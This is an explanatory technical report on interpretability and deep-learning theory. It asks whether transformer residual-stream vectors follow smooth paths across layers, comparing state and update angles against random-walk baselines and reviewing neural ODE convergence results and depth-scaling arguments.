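# Do transformer representations change smoothly from layer to layer?

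## The residual stream, layer updates and what smoothness means

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Some small research models have six layers, and GPT-3 has 96. Each layer adds something to a token's vector rather than replacing it, so the vector follows a path through the stack, one step per layer. This report asks whether that path is smooth. It is smooth if successive steps point in related directions, so that the layers look like small steps in one continuous motion. If each step has little to do with the one before, the path resembles a random walk. The answer bears on whether layers build on one another, gradually refine one answer, or all make much the same correction with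 errors that partly cancel.

A token's vector changes little from one layer to the next, but that doesn't show that it follows a smooth path. In *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Zhong, Fang and colleagues (2026) compared the vectors before and after each layer of LLaDA-8B-Instruct, a 32-layer model that generates text by filling in masked tokens over many passes. The average similarity was 0.930, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle, and they interpreted this as smooth evolution across layers. But a path whose steps share no direction would score about 0.95 on the same measure.

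### What a layer adds

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues call the running vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). Here h_0 is the vector a token starts with (its embedding), and h_l is the vector after layer l, where l runs from 1 to the depth L. Each vector has d entries, where d ranges from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones.

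Each layer has two sublayers. Attention comes first and brings in information from other tokens. A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, then works on each token separately. Ahead of each sublayer, a normalisation step copies the stream and rescales the copy to a standard length. In symbols:

a_l = h_(l−1) + Attention(Norm(h_(l−1)))

h_l = a_l + MLP(Norm(a_l))

The update, Δh_l, is everything the layer has added by the end, the attention part plus the MLP part. So the rule for one layer is h_l = h_(l−1) + Δh_l, and the final vector is the embedding plus all the updates:

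h_L = h_0 + Δh_1 + Δh_2 + … + Δh_L

*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) splits the same sum further, with a separate term for each attention head, but following the path from layer to layer requires only the totals.

Because of the normalisation, a sublayer's input depends almost entirely on the direction of the residual stream vector rather than its length. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026) gives this as its reason for tracking angles. An update of fixed size turns a long vector less than a short one.

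Elhage and colleagues write of the residual stream's "deeply linear structure", and the final vector is a sum of updates, but each update is a nonlinear function of the stream that enters the layer. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, a technical note, examines what happens when researchers add a vector v to the stream partway up, as they do to steer a model. In a linear network the final state would shift by a simple function of v, but in a transformer every later update changes as well, because the MLPs and normalisation respond nonlinearly and attention draws on other tokens. The note also points out that a network with no residual connections is "linear" in the same trivial sense, since its final state is a sum of layer outputs with weight one on the last and zero on all the others. The updates therefore describe the path a vector took on one input, but not the path it would have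 taken with a layer missing. For example, removing layer 5 removes Δh_5 and also alters Δh_6 and every update above it.

### Two angles, and a third that resembles them

The cosine of the angle between two vectors u and v is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

It equals 1 when they point the same way, 0 at a right angle and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

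The state angle is the angle between the stream before a layer and the stream after it, h_(l−1) and h_l. The update angle is the angle between the updates of two neighbouring layers, Δh_l and Δh_(l+1). When the stream's norm is much larger than the norms of the updates, the updates can change direction sharply from layer to layer while the stream's direction hardly changes. Liu and colleagues measured both angles in trained language models and found small state angles and large update angles through most of the stack.

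A further angle turns up in the literature and is easy to confuse with the update angle. It compares an update with the stream it joins. He, Zhang and Yan (2026), in *Disentangling Representation Evolution in Transformers through Directional Decomposition*, split every update into a part parallel to the incoming stream and a part perpendicular to it:

h_l = (1 + α) h_(l−1) + (perpendicular part)

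The parallel part only lengthens or shortens the stream, by the factor 1 + α, and the perpendicular part turns it. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) reports that updates are nearly perpendicular to the stream in the middle layers and closer to its direction in later ones. This helps show how much each layer turns the stream, but it doesn't determine the update angle. If a vector's tip moves around a circle in small steps, each step is almost perpendicular to the vector and points almost the same way as the previous step. In a random walk in many dimensions, each step is also nearly perpendicular to the current position, but its direction is unrelated to that of the previous step.

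### What unrelated directions look like

To judge whether two updates are unrelated, we need to know what angle two random directions would form. In a plane, every angle from 0 to 180 degrees is equally likely. In d dimensions, the probability density of an angle θ is proportional to (sin θ)^(d−2), which concentrates around 90 degrees as d grows. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) illustrates this by treating one direction as the north pole of a high-dimensional sphere, almost all of whose surface lies close to the equator. Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013) proved in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* that the deviations from 90 degrees approach a normal distribution with a spread of about 1/√d radians.

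The typical cosine between random directions is therefore about 1/√d. For d = 1,024, the width of the small open model Pythia-410M, it is 0.03, which corresponds to an angle 1.8 degrees from perpendicular, and 95% of random pairs form an angle between roughly 86.5 and 93.5 degrees. An update angle of 78 degrees has a cosine of 0.2, more than six times the typical chance value, even though it is close to perpendicular and would look like no correlation on most plots. So in a wide model, weakly related directions can be distinguished from unrelated ones.

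The 1/√d yardstick assumes that all directions are equally likely, but in trained models the vectors are concentrated in part of the space. In *TextNCA* (2026), a study of a language model with repeated steps of local attention, the median cosine between arbitrary pairs of tokens in a 15-token prompt rose from 0.22 at the embedding to 0.43 at the final step. These figures compare states of different tokens, so they do not carry over directly to updates of one token. But if updates share a common direction for reasons unrelated to depth, that alone will raise their cosines above 1/√d, so a baseline measured in the same model is safer than zero. Liu and colleagues similarly concede that their own update angles could not settle the matter without a calibrated reference, which they trained small networks to get.

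### Three properties that share one name

People use "smooth" for at least three different properties of the path. Neighbouring states may be close, meaning that the state angle is small. Neighbouring updates may be aligned, meaning that the update angle is small. Or the path may have a derivative in the limit of many layers, meaning that as the network gets deeper, its path approaches a single curve with a definite direction at every point. A path with this third property also has close states and aligned updates, provided there are enough layers and the vector keeps moving. Neither of the first two properties guarantees the third. A random walk is the standard example of a path with close states but no aligned updates and no derivative.

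A short calculation makes this concrete. Suppose the stream starts at zero, every update has the same length a, and all the updates are at right angles to one another. By Pythagoras, h_l has length a√l. The next update is perpendicular to everything already in the stream, so the dot product of h_l with h_(l+1) is just the squared length of h_l, which is a²l. Divide by the two lengths:

cos(h_l, h_(l+1)) = a²l / (a√l · a√(l+1)) = √(l/(l+1))

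The length a drops out.

| Layers so far (l) | cos(h_l, h_(l+1)) | State angle | Update angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 45° | 90° |
| 4 | 0.89 | 27° | 90° |
| 12 | 0.96 | 16° | 90° |
| 24 | 0.98 | 12° | 90° |
| 95 | 0.99 | 6° | 90° |

By the twelfth layer, neighbouring states have a cosine of 0.96, even though the updates are unrelated to one another. The stream is by then a sum of twelve vectors, so adding one more changes its direction only slightly. A large initial embedding would make neighbouring states even closer.

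Averaged over a 32-layer stack, the formula gives about 0.95, slightly more than the 0.930 that Zhong and colleagues measured. Orthogonal updates would also produce two of their other signs of smoothness. The first is that similarity falls gradually as layers get further apart. With orthogonal updates, the cosine between layer l and a later layer m is √(l/m), which also falls gradually and is 0.71 between layers 12 and 24. *Write Back the Δ* (2026) reports the same general pattern in 1,000 stretches of web text, with adjacent states highly similar and changes accumulating over depth. The second is that each update points partly towards the final state, which Zhong and colleagues contrasted with "orthogonal drift". But each update is part of the remaining change from h_l to h_L, so even orthogonal updates point partly in that direction. Their cosine with the remaining change is 1/√(L−l), which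 in a 32-layer model is 0.18 at the bottom, 0.25 halfway up and 1 at the last layer. Only cosines above those values would count against drift. Zhong and colleagues' separate finding that deeper layers predict the final text better does not depend on these cosines.

The same arithmetic also shows that close states do not by themselves mean the layers are doing very little. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) classes late layers as "idle" because adjacent states there have a cosine above 95%. In the orthogonal stack, every layer from the eleventh onwards would meet that test, even though each adds a direction that the stream did not contain before. Some late layers may well be dispensable, but testing that would require removing them.

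In *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026) show more generally that layers can be similar even when their updates are orthogonal. They use centered kernel alignment (CKA), which scores the similarity of two layers over many inputs from 0 to 1. Under orthogonal updates of equal size, the CKA between layers i and j is i/j, the square of the cosine above. In their simulation of a 32-layer stack of width 1,024 with orthogonal updates, adjacent layers scored between 0.911 and 0.9999, depending on how large the updates were relative to the stream. In sixteen trained language models, the average for adjacent layers ranged from 0.86 to 0.99. When updates are relatively small, they write, neighbouring states stay close "regardless of what the layer computes". Finding out whether updates are aligned therefore requires measuring the updates themselves, because the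 closeness of states is not evidence either way.

Having a derivative is a more demanding property because it concerns a family of networks of increasing depth. Layer l of an L-layer network sits at normalised depth l/L, so each layer covers a length of 1/L. The speed of the path at a layer is then the length of the update divided by 1/L. Suppose the stream must end at a distance of 1 from where it started, and all updates have equal length. If they all point the same way, each must have length 1/L, and the speed is 1 however many layers there are. If they are mutually orthogonal, L updates of length ε move the stream only ε√L, so each must have length 1/√L, and the speed is √L. With 100 layers, the orthogonal updates have length 0.1 and the speed is 10; with 10,000 layers, they have length 0.01 and the speed is 100. In the orthogonal case, neighbouring states get closer together as L grows,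 but the derivative increases without bound.

Partly aligned updates do not guarantee a derivative either. If neighbouring updates had a cosine similarity of 0.7 at every depth, and the correlation faded over the next several layers, the path through a 24-layer network would look fairly smooth. Over 10,000 layers, the turns would add up and the path would become a random walk again, with longer effective steps. For a derivative to exist, the angle between neighbouring updates has to shrink towards zero as layers are added, which nobody can check in a single model.

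Curvature estimates need care for the same reason. *Curved Inference* (Manson, 2025) treats the stream as a curve through depth and estimates its velocity and acceleration from each run of three neighbouring states in a 26-layer and a 28-layer model. By these estimates, the path bends even for neutral prompts. But any three points give a curvature value, whether or not the path would approach a smooth curve in a deeper version of the model. In *Scaling ResNets in the Large-depth Regime*, Marion, Fermanian and colleagues (2022) proved that residual networks with independent random weights approach a continuous version of the random walk as depth grows. The smooth limit, called a neural ordinary differential equation (neural ODE), arises instead when the weights of nearby layers are suitably correlated.

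## When a deep residual network approaches a smooth path

Euler's method, the simplest way to solve a differential equation on a computer, moves a point forward in short straight steps, and a residual layer has the form of one such step. Chen, Rubanova, Bettencourt and Duvenaud used this resemblance to define a type of model, the neural ODE, in *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (2018). Mathematicians have since worked out several sets of conditions under which a deep residual network follows the solution of a differential equation. The simplest of these conditions do not hold for most networks in use.

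### A residual layer as an Euler step

Let s be normalised depth, running from 0 to 1, and suppose the vector h moves with a velocity F that depends on its position and on the depth:

dh/ds = F(h, s)

Over a short stretch of length 1/L the velocity barely changes, so Euler's method treats it as constant:

h(s + 1/L) ≈ h(s) + (1/L) F(h(s), s)

A residual layer computes h_l = h_(l−1) + Δh_l. This is the same as an Euler step of size 1/L if the update Δh_l is 1/L times the velocity F at that depth, where L is the number of layers. Chen and colleagues built a model based on the limit of infinitely many layers. It replaces the fixed stack of layers with a neural network that computes F and a numerical solver that takes the steps.

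On its own, the match means very little. Take any stack of layers, call L times each update the velocity at that depth, and join up the values in between. The stack is now an Euler scheme for some differential equation. What needs proof is that the true solution of that equation stays close to the path the network takes. Sander, Ablin and Peyré (2022), in *Do Residual Neural Networks discretize Neural Ordinary Differential Equations?*, bounded the gap between the two:

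|h_l − h(l/L)| ≤ C_N (e^K − 1) / (2KL)

Here K is a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast the velocity can change as the vector moves. When K is zero the bound becomes C_N/(2L). C_N is the largest size, over the region the path passes through, of

∂F/∂s + (∂F/∂h) F

This is the acceleration of the path. The ∂F/∂s term is the change in velocity due to depth alone, and the rest is the change due to the vector's own motion. An Euler step ignores acceleration, so its error is about half the acceleration times 1/L². Over L steps, these errors add up to a total of order C_N/L.

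Sander and colleagues use N for depth, and C_N has that subscript because it can grow as layers are added. Between two neighbouring layers, ∂F/∂s is L times the difference between their velocities. If that difference stays at 0.5 however deep the network is, C_N is about 0.5L and the bound stops shrinking. If the difference falls as 1/L, C_N stays fixed and the gap closes at rate 1/L. A deep residual network therefore approximates a differential equation when neighbouring layers compute nearly the same thing from the same input, and the difference between them shrinks as the network gets deeper.

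Sander and colleagues give two examples in which the gap never closes. In one, layer n, counting from zero, has velocity n whatever its input. The network moves a distance of (0 + 1 + … + (L−1))/L = (L−1)/2. The equation that joins the layers has velocity Ls and moves L/2, so the gap is ½ at every depth. This failure is fairly mild, since all the updates point the same way and the gap shrinks relative to the distance travelled. The gap persists because the velocities grow without limit as the network gets deeper.

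In the example with alternating signs, each layer has a single weight, +1 or −1 in turn, and its velocity is the square of that weight. Every layer therefore adds 1/L, and a network that starts at 0 follows a smooth path to 1. If the equation is built by interpolating linearly between the weights, the weight passes through 0 between layers, its square averages 1/3, and the solution ends at 1/3 instead of 1. Interpolating between the velocities would have given exactly 1, because they are all equal. Jagged weights therefore don't rule out a smooth path, which complicates the experiments below, since most of them examine weights.

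Two solutions of the same well-behaved differential equation never cross, because each position and depth has only one velocity, but paths through a residual network can. Sander and colleagues trained 300-layer networks on two one-dimensional functions. For one function the paths were smooth and stayed apart, and for the other they were jagged and crossed. So the function a network has to learn can by itself keep the network's paths from being smooth.

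### Layers that start close together stay close

The same paper proves a positive result for linear layers, where the velocity is a matrix θ_l times the vector. If the matrices start small, neighbouring ones start within C_0/L of each other, and the initial loss is low, then neighbouring matrices stay within C/L of each other throughout training, for some fixed C. If the starting matrices also approach a definite function of depth as layers are added, the trained ones do too, and the network converges to a neural ODE at rate 1/L. The proof uses gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

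The gradient for a layer depends on the vector that enters it and on the error signal that comes back from the layers above. Both change by only about 1/L from one layer to the next, so neighbouring layers receive almost the same updates. If their weights start out similar, training keeps them similar. Training has no obvious way to create that similarity, because two layers that start from independent random weights and receive nearly equal updates end up about as different as they began.

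In practice, networks usually start from independent random weights. To see what training produces at great depth, Cohen, Cont and colleagues (2021) trained simple networks, with one weight matrix and one multiplier per layer, in *Scaling Properties of Deep Residual Networks*. They used up to 10,321 layers for a synthetic regression task and up to 942 for handwritten digits. They then plotted individual trained weights against the layer index and split each curve into a smooth trend and an irregular remainder.

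The result depended on the activation function, the nonlinear function that each layer applies to its numbers. With tanh, an S-shaped curve, the weights varied smoothly with depth, and the rescaled difference between neighbouring layers fell roughly as 1/√L, where L is the number of layers. With ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones alone, the weights varied irregularly from layer to layer, and their running sum resembled a random walk. Cohen and colleagues removed the irregular part and recomputed the training loss. The loss did not change for tanh but rose about tenfold for ReLU, so the ReLU networks depended on the irregular part of their weights.

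Deep convolutional networks, a type used for images, behaved in neither way. Their largest weights hardly shrank as depth increased from 8 to 121 layers, and the pattern suggested that a limited number of weights stay large while the rest shrink. Such weights produce a path with jumps, which neither kind of differential equation describes.

For the smooth and the random-walk cases, Cohen and colleagues proved what the limiting path would be. Smooth weights that shrink with depth, as the tanh weights did, lead to an ODE, though a different one from Chen and colleagues':

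dH/ds = A(s) H + b(s)

The activation function drops out of the limit because the inputs to each tanh shrink as depth grows, and tanh is almost linear near zero. Random-walk weights can lead instead to a stochastic differential equation, in which random noise continually perturbs the vector in addition to its velocity, so the path has no derivative. The proof requires a smooth activation function, so for ReLU the stochastic limit remains a plausible interpretation of the plots. *Asymptotic Analysis of Deep Residual Networks* (Cont, Rossier and Xu, 2023) finds the same regimes and derives matching limits for the error signals that travel backwards through the network.

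Even in these theorems, irregular weights don't always give an irregular path. If the multiplier in front of each layer shrinks as 1/L^α, with α between 0 and 1, and the smooth part of the weights shrinks at the matching rate, the random parts of all the updates add up to a total of size 1/L^α, which vanishes with depth and leaves an ODE. But when α is below ½, the random part of each single update is larger than its smooth part, and the ratio between them grows as layers are added.

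The comparison between activation functions is also confounded by a difference in multipliers. The tanh networks used one positive multiplier for all layers, while each ReLU layer had its own multiplier, which could be positive or negative, and the trained signs changed constantly from layer to layer. Some of the irregularity might come from these separate, signed multipliers.

### A limit that survives training, and what it costs

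Marion's 2022 result on random weights did not cover what training does to them. *Implicit Regularization of Deep Residual Networks towards Neural ODEs* (Marion, Wu and colleagues, 2023) extended Sander and colleagues' result to nonlinear layers, each a two-layer perceptron with a smooth activation function and a multiplier of 1/L. The inner weight matrix starts from the same random values in every layer, and the outer one starts at zero. Under those conditions, and with limits on the size of the gradients, the weights of neighbouring layers stay within K/L of each other for any fixed training time, where K is a new constant, and the trained network converges to a neural ODE that still contains the activation function. In the proof, K grows exponentially with training time, but in a synthetic test the actual differences grew much more slowly. If the hidden layers are also wide enough in proportion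 to the number of training examples, and the target values are small, the limit holds however long training lasts and the resulting ODE fits the training data exactly.

This doesn't contradict Cohen and colleagues, because ReLU and independent starting weights both break the assumptions. Marion and colleagues tested those assumptions one at a time on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, using convolutional layers with a 1/L multiplier. They judged smoothness by eye from plots of randomly chosen weights.

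| Activation | Starting weights | Test accuracy | Smooth after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (linear) | Same in every layer | 59.8% | Yes |
| None (linear) | Independent | 59.6% | No |
| GELU (a smooth relative of ReLU) | Same in every layer | 79.9% | Yes |
| GELU | Independent | 85.7% | No |
| ReLU | Same in every layer | 88.1% | No |
| ReLU | Independent | 88.4% | No |

Among the nonlinear networks, the only one with smooth weights was also the least accurate. The GELU rows are the best comparison because they differ only in their starting weights, and independent starting weights gave almost six points higher accuracy. Marion and colleagues acknowledge this gap. One dataset and one family of image networks can't show that smoothness lowers accuracy in general, but the table doesn't support the idea that training leads to smooth weights because they work better. It also shows that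 with ReLU, starting with smooth weights isn't enough to end with them, which Marion and colleagues prove in a simple case.

### Multiplying updates by 1/L or by 1/√L

All the convergence proofs depend on the size of each update, and people who design very deep networks disagree about the right size. Layers with independent random weights produce nearly orthogonal updates, so by the earlier calculation each update must shrink as 1/√L for the total distance moved to stay fixed as depth grows. If the updates are multiplied by 1/L instead, their sum has a length of only about 1/√L, so a very deep untrained network passes its input through almost unchanged.

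Hayou and Yang (2023), in *Width and Depth Limits Commute in Residual Networks*, call 1/√L "the only non-trivial scaling" for the multiplier on each layer's update in a network of L layers. Their result applies to the forward pass at initialization, when the weights are random. Training moves many layers in related directions, and if the learned parts of the L updates are aligned, a multiplier of 1/L is enough for them to move the vector a fixed distance. As L approaches infinity, the random contributions from initialization still make the path stochastic at 1/√L, whereas at 1/L they cancel and leave only what the layers have in common.

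*Tensor Programs VI* (2023) gives a different argument for 1/√L. It considers networks so wide and deep that their behaviour settles to a limit, and ranks the possible multipliers and learning rates by what the network can learn. For blocks with a single layer of weights, it finds one best choice, called Depth-μP, which maximises both feature learning and "feature diversity" (roughly, how much the layers' computations differ). If neighbouring layers are nearly copies, as a neural ODE in the strict sense requires, extra depth adds little diversity. Consistent with this, the absolute-value activation, which scored highest on diversity, also performed significantly better in experiments.

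But the blocks of a transformer have more than one layer of weights, and for those *Tensor Programs VI* reports fundamental limitations in every infinite-depth limit it considers, including in tests on a transformer trained on web text. *Don't be lazy* (2025) proposes 1/L for such blocks, as part of a recipe called CompleteP. Chizat (2025), in *The Hidden Width of Deep ResNets*, explains why 1/√L causes problems. Take a block that multiplies its input by U, applies an activation function and multiplies the result by V. Training moves U in a direction that depends on V, so the effects on the stream add up across layers instead of cancelling. If each effect had a fixed size before the 1/√L multiplier, the sum over L layers would grow like √L and training would diverge. A stable learning rate therefore has to make each block's internal change smaller as the stack gets deeper. In the limit, training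 U no longer changes the features inside its own block, and the block behaves as a linear function of its weights, which is what "lazy" means in the title of *Don't be lazy*.

A block with one layer of weights has no inner features of this kind to lose, so the argument for Depth-μP still holds there. The dispute is about deeper blocks, where the argument for 1/L looks stronger. *ResNets of All Shapes and Sizes* (Chaintron, Chizat and Maass, 2026) makes the same distinction. Chizat also points out that in the CompleteP experiments on large-scale language modelling, transformers with the 1/L multiplier reached optimal performance even though they compute almost nothing at the start of training.

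The multiplier may matter less in shallower networks. Sander and colleagues added a 1/L factor to ResNet-101, a standard image network. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 95.5% with or without the factor, and on the larger ImageNet the two versions scored 77.9% and 77.8%. However, Cohen and colleagues cite earlier evidence that the factor can lower accuracy.

### Layers as independent samples

A multiplier of 1/L seems to favour layers that are near-copies of their neighbours, and the proofs by Sander and Marion do assume that layers start out that way. Chizat shows that they don't have to. His networks (with M units in each of L layers, where a unit might be one hidden neuron) start from independent random weights in every layer:

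h_l = h_(l−1) + (1/(LM)) × (sum of the M unit outputs)

As L grows, the path converges to the solution of what Chizat calls the Neural Mean ODE:

dh/ds = average of the unit output over the distribution of weights at depth s

Each layer acts as a small random sample from that distribution. One sample may estimate the average velocity poorly, but the vector barely moves over a short stretch of depth, so many layers sample the velocity at nearly the same place and their errors cancel. Chizat compares this with stochastic gradient descent, which takes small steps based on random batches of data and still follows the path that the full dataset would give. The factor 1/L corresponds to the learning rate and M to the batch size.

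The distance between the network and the smooth path is of order

1/L + 1/√(LM)

The 1/L term is the ordinary Euler error, and the other term is sampling error. The sampling error depends only on the product LM (layers times units per layer), so greater depth can compensate for smaller width, and the result holds even with one unit per layer. In a small experiment with ten training examples, a residual stream of width 10 and 100 steps of gradient descent, the error closely matched 0.15/L + 0.22/√(LM). For 100 layers with one unit each, this formula gives an Euler error of 0.0015 and a sampling error of 0.022.

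Training is the hard part of the proof because gradient descent could in principle make the layers' random errors depend on one another. But in a deep enough stack, each unit affects the others only through the residual stream and the backpropagated error signal. Both are averages over many units, so units that start out independent stay almost independent. The distribution from which the weights seem to be drawn varies smoothly with depth, although the weights themselves can jump at every layer.

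This bears directly on the update angle. Suppose each update is (1/L)(m + e_l), where m is a trend that nearby layers share and the e_l are random parts, of equal length, at right angles to m and to one another. Let r be the squared length of the random part divided by that of the trend. The cosine between neighbouring updates is then 1/(1 + r), which doesn't depend on the number of layers. Over the whole stack, however, the trend moves the vector by |m| and the random parts move it by only |m|√(r/L). With r = 24, so that the random part of each update is about five times as long as the trend:

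| Layers | Cosine of neighbouring updates | Update angle | Random movement relative to trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0.04 | 88° | 100% |
| 96 | 0.04 | 88° | 50% |
| 2,400 | 0.04 | 88° | 10% |
| 240,000 | 0.04 | 88° | 1% |

The path comes arbitrarily close to a straight line while neighbouring updates stay almost perpendicular. In the same way, a staircase with smaller and smaller steps approaches a ramp, although every tread meets its riser at a right angle. The previous section's test for a derivative, that the angle between updates shrinks towards zero, is therefore stricter than necessary for the positions along the path to approach a smooth curve. For that, the steps only need to average out to a definite direction over short stretches of depth. The angle test applies if the directions of the individual steps must also converge.

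Nearly uncorrelated neighbouring updates therefore neither refute nor support a smooth limit. The top row of the table is closest to the depth of many real models. At 24 layers, random movement is as large as the trend, so calling the path smooth would describe a much deeper network that nobody has trained. To tell a weak trend from a pure random walk, one can add up the updates in blocks of k layers and compare neighbouring blocks. Under the same assumptions, the cosine between neighbouring blocks is k/(k + r), which rises towards 1 as the blocks get longer, whereas for a random walk it stays at zero. With r = 24, the cosine reaches 0.5 when each block has 24 layers, so the test needs a network of at least 48 layers to reach that value.

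Chizat's analysis of two-layer perceptron blocks gives a way to estimate r in a language model. He also tracks the width d of the stream, and the sampling error becomes √(d/(LM)), which implies that r is roughly d/M times an unknown constant. Chaintron and colleagues note that M is three to four times d in the Llama 3 language models. If the constant were about 1, neighbouring MLP updates would have a cosine of nearly 0.8, or an angle of around 40 degrees. Liu and colleagues found larger update angles in language models. The constant may be much larger in practice, or these models may be outside the regime the theorem describes. This rough estimate suggests that independent starting weights alone would not make neighbouring updates close to perpendicular in a network of that shape.

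### How much of this applies to attention

Cohen and colleagues studied only fully connected and convolutional layers, as did Cont and colleagues in a follow-up. Sander and colleagues' bound on the gap holds for any residual layer that is smooth enough, including attention, but their result about training is for linear layers. Marion and colleagues' theorem for a fixed training time extends to a transformer modified to make its attention Lipschitz. Their result for unlimited training relies on a wide-network condition, which they prove only for perceptron blocks.

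In Chizat's general theorem, a unit can be an attention head, with M the number of heads. The theorem assumes that a unit's output and its derivative are both Lipschitz, which Chizat calls quite restrictive. It also doesn't specify how the error depends on the width of the stream. Chizat gives a limiting equation for a transformer as well, in which the velocity is half the average attention output plus half the average MLP output. Running attention and the MLP in sequence, as real transformers do, leads to the same equation as running them in parallel, because the difference between the two vanishes as the steps get smaller.

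The bound that does track width covers perceptron blocks only, and so does its extension by Chaintron and colleagues, who let depth, hidden width and stream width all grow together. Their total error is of order

1/L + √(d/(LM)) + 1/√d

For 32 layers, a stream of width 4,096 and M = 3.5d, the three terms are about 0.03, 0.09 and 0.02, ignoring constants. The paper describes the result as applying "formally" to transformers, provided that the vectors attention heads use to match tokens keep the same number of dimensions as the model grows. The Llama 3.1 models meet that condition, with 128 dimensions at every model size.

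Two other gaps separate these theorems from a trained language model. Chaintron and colleagues leave out the normalisation step that every transformer sublayer has. The constants in their bound also grow faster than exponentially with the number of training steps and examples, so the bound is uninformative for a training run of ordinary length. They expect better proofs could make these constants much better. Their own experiments closely match the predicted error in the stream, but stop after 15 steps on ten examples.

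## What correlated and uncorrelated updates would say about the division of labour

The limit theorems concern the path of the vector, which is a separate question from how the layers divide the work. Liu and colleagues compare the three main accounts of that division in language models: compositional assembly, procedural assembly (smooth refinement) and ensemble averaging. These accounts predict different angles between updates, but the angle between neighbouring layers' updates is weaker evidence for telling them apart than it seems.

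### Three accounts and the angles they predict

In composition, each layer builds a new level on what earlier layers produced. Early layers of a language model might handle syntax, middle layers meaning and late layers reasoning. The representation of an easy input would stop changing early, because it needs fewer levels. A deeper network would have the same lower levels as a shallower one, at the same layer numbers, with new levels on top. Layer 10 would therefore turn the residual stream by about the same angle in a 24-layer model as in a 48-layer one.

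If layers build on each other's results, problems with more steps should also use later layers, since each step needs the result of the one before. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, looked for this pattern, mainly in Llama 3.1 models, and did not find it in harder maths problems or in questions with more reasoning steps. They acknowledge that layers in the first half of the model may still build on one another.

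Composition doesn't imply a particular angle between updates. If successive layers write unrelated features, their updates are nearly perpendicular. But if one layer writes a feature x and the next replaces it with a perpendicular feature y of the same length, the updates are x and y − x, which have a cosine of −0.71 and an angle of 135 degrees between them.

Under smooth refinement, the layers are small steps along one smooth path, as in a neural ODE. Doubling the number of layers, L, halves each step, so the state angle falls as 1/L. The update angle falls too. If the path bends steadily by 90 degrees in total, neighbouring updates differ by about 4 degrees with 24 layers and about 1 degree with 96.

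Many researchers use "refinement" in a looser sense that does not require small update angles. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) describe models as guessing common words in early layers, then refining those guesses in later layers by replacing them with words that fit the context. This could happen whether the representation follows a smooth path or a jagged one across layers.

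Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, define refinement more precisely as an update that points partly downhill, against the gradient of the loss with respect to the stream. They found this in every block of the image networks they tested, most clearly in the later blocks. But two updates can both point partly downhill and still be almost perpendicular. If each has a cosine of 0.2 with the same downhill direction, and their remaining components are perpendicular to each other, the cosine between the updates is 0.2², or 0.04.

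The idea of ensemble averaging goes back to *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (Veit, Wilber and Belongie, 2016). Two residual blocks turn an input x into x + f₁(x) + f₂(x + f₁(x)). Data can pass through each block or around it, so n blocks give 2ⁿ paths from input to output. Veit and colleagues found that the paths in image networks did not depend strongly on one another and behaved much like an ensemble (a group of models whose predictions are combined), though not a strict one.

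Averaging independent paths reduces error only if they all estimate the same thing, and they could be doing different jobs. Liu and colleagues therefore add the condition that each layer, or small group of layers, makes the same correction with a different error. Each contributes about 1/L of the total, so the state angle falls as 1/L, as in smooth refinement. The update angle stays fixed because neighbouring layers' errors differ as much in a deep model as in a shallow one.

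| Account | State angle | State angle as layers are added | Update angle | Update angle as layers are added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composition | Large where a layer builds a new level; near zero once an easy input is finished | Same at a given layer number | Around 90° for unrelated features, more if layers overwrite | No systematic change |
| Smooth refinement | Small in every layer | Falls as 1/L | Small | Falls roughly as 1/L |
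| Ensemble averaging | Small in every layer | Falls as 1/L | Below 90°, by an amount that depends on the noise | Stays fixed |

State angles can thus separate composition from the other two accounts, but only update angles can separate smooth refinement from averaging. The smooth refinement row, however, covers only paths whose individual steps point in similar directions. In Chizat's sampled-layer limit, the path is smooth only on average, and the update angle stays fixed, as in the bottom row.

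### A shared part plus noise

Large update angles are sometimes a sign of averaging, but averaging does not predict angles of exactly 90 degrees. To see why, take the previous section's split of each update into a trend and a random part, but suppose that all the layers share the trend, not just nearby ones:

Δh_l = m + e_l

Here m is the shared correction, and e_l is independent noise with the same squared length σ² in every layer. The cosine between any two updates, the 1/(1 + r) of the previous section, is then

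c = |m|² / (|m|² + σ²)

Inverting and squaring the earlier ratio of random movement to trend gives the signal-to-noise ratio after L layers:

L|m|²/σ² = Lc / (1 − c)

For a 24-layer model:

| Cosine between updates (c) | Update angle | Angle between one update and m | Signal-to-noise ratio after 24 layers | Angle between the sum and m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 87° | 77° | 1.3 | 42° |
| 0.2 | 78° | 63° | 6 | 22° |

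When the cosine between updates is 0.05, an angle of 87 degrees, each update points mostly in the wrong direction, but the sum of 24 is much closer to the right one. Averaging can therefore still help at this angle, but so small a correlation is hard to detect in a single pair of updates. In a model of width 1,024, a cosine of 0.05 is only about 1.6 times the typical chance value, so detecting it requires averaging over many tokens.

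If c is zero, m has zero length and the layers have no common correction. Extra layers then add new directions to the stream, but their errors have no shared estimate to cancel around. Layers with separate jobs would produce such updates more naturally than averaging.

That conclusion depends on both assumptions, independent noise and equal steps. Take the noise first. Every layer reads the stream, so it could in principle undo the error of the layer before it. If it did so completely, each update would be

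Δh_l = m + e_l − e_(l−1)

and the cosine between neighbouring updates would be (|m|² − σ²) / (|m|² + 2σ²). When m is as long as the noise, this is exactly zero, although every layer shares m. The result is also more accurate than ordinary averaging, because all the noise cancels except the last layer's. Updates two or more layers apart would have a cosine of 1/3, so comparing distant layers would reveal the shared part.

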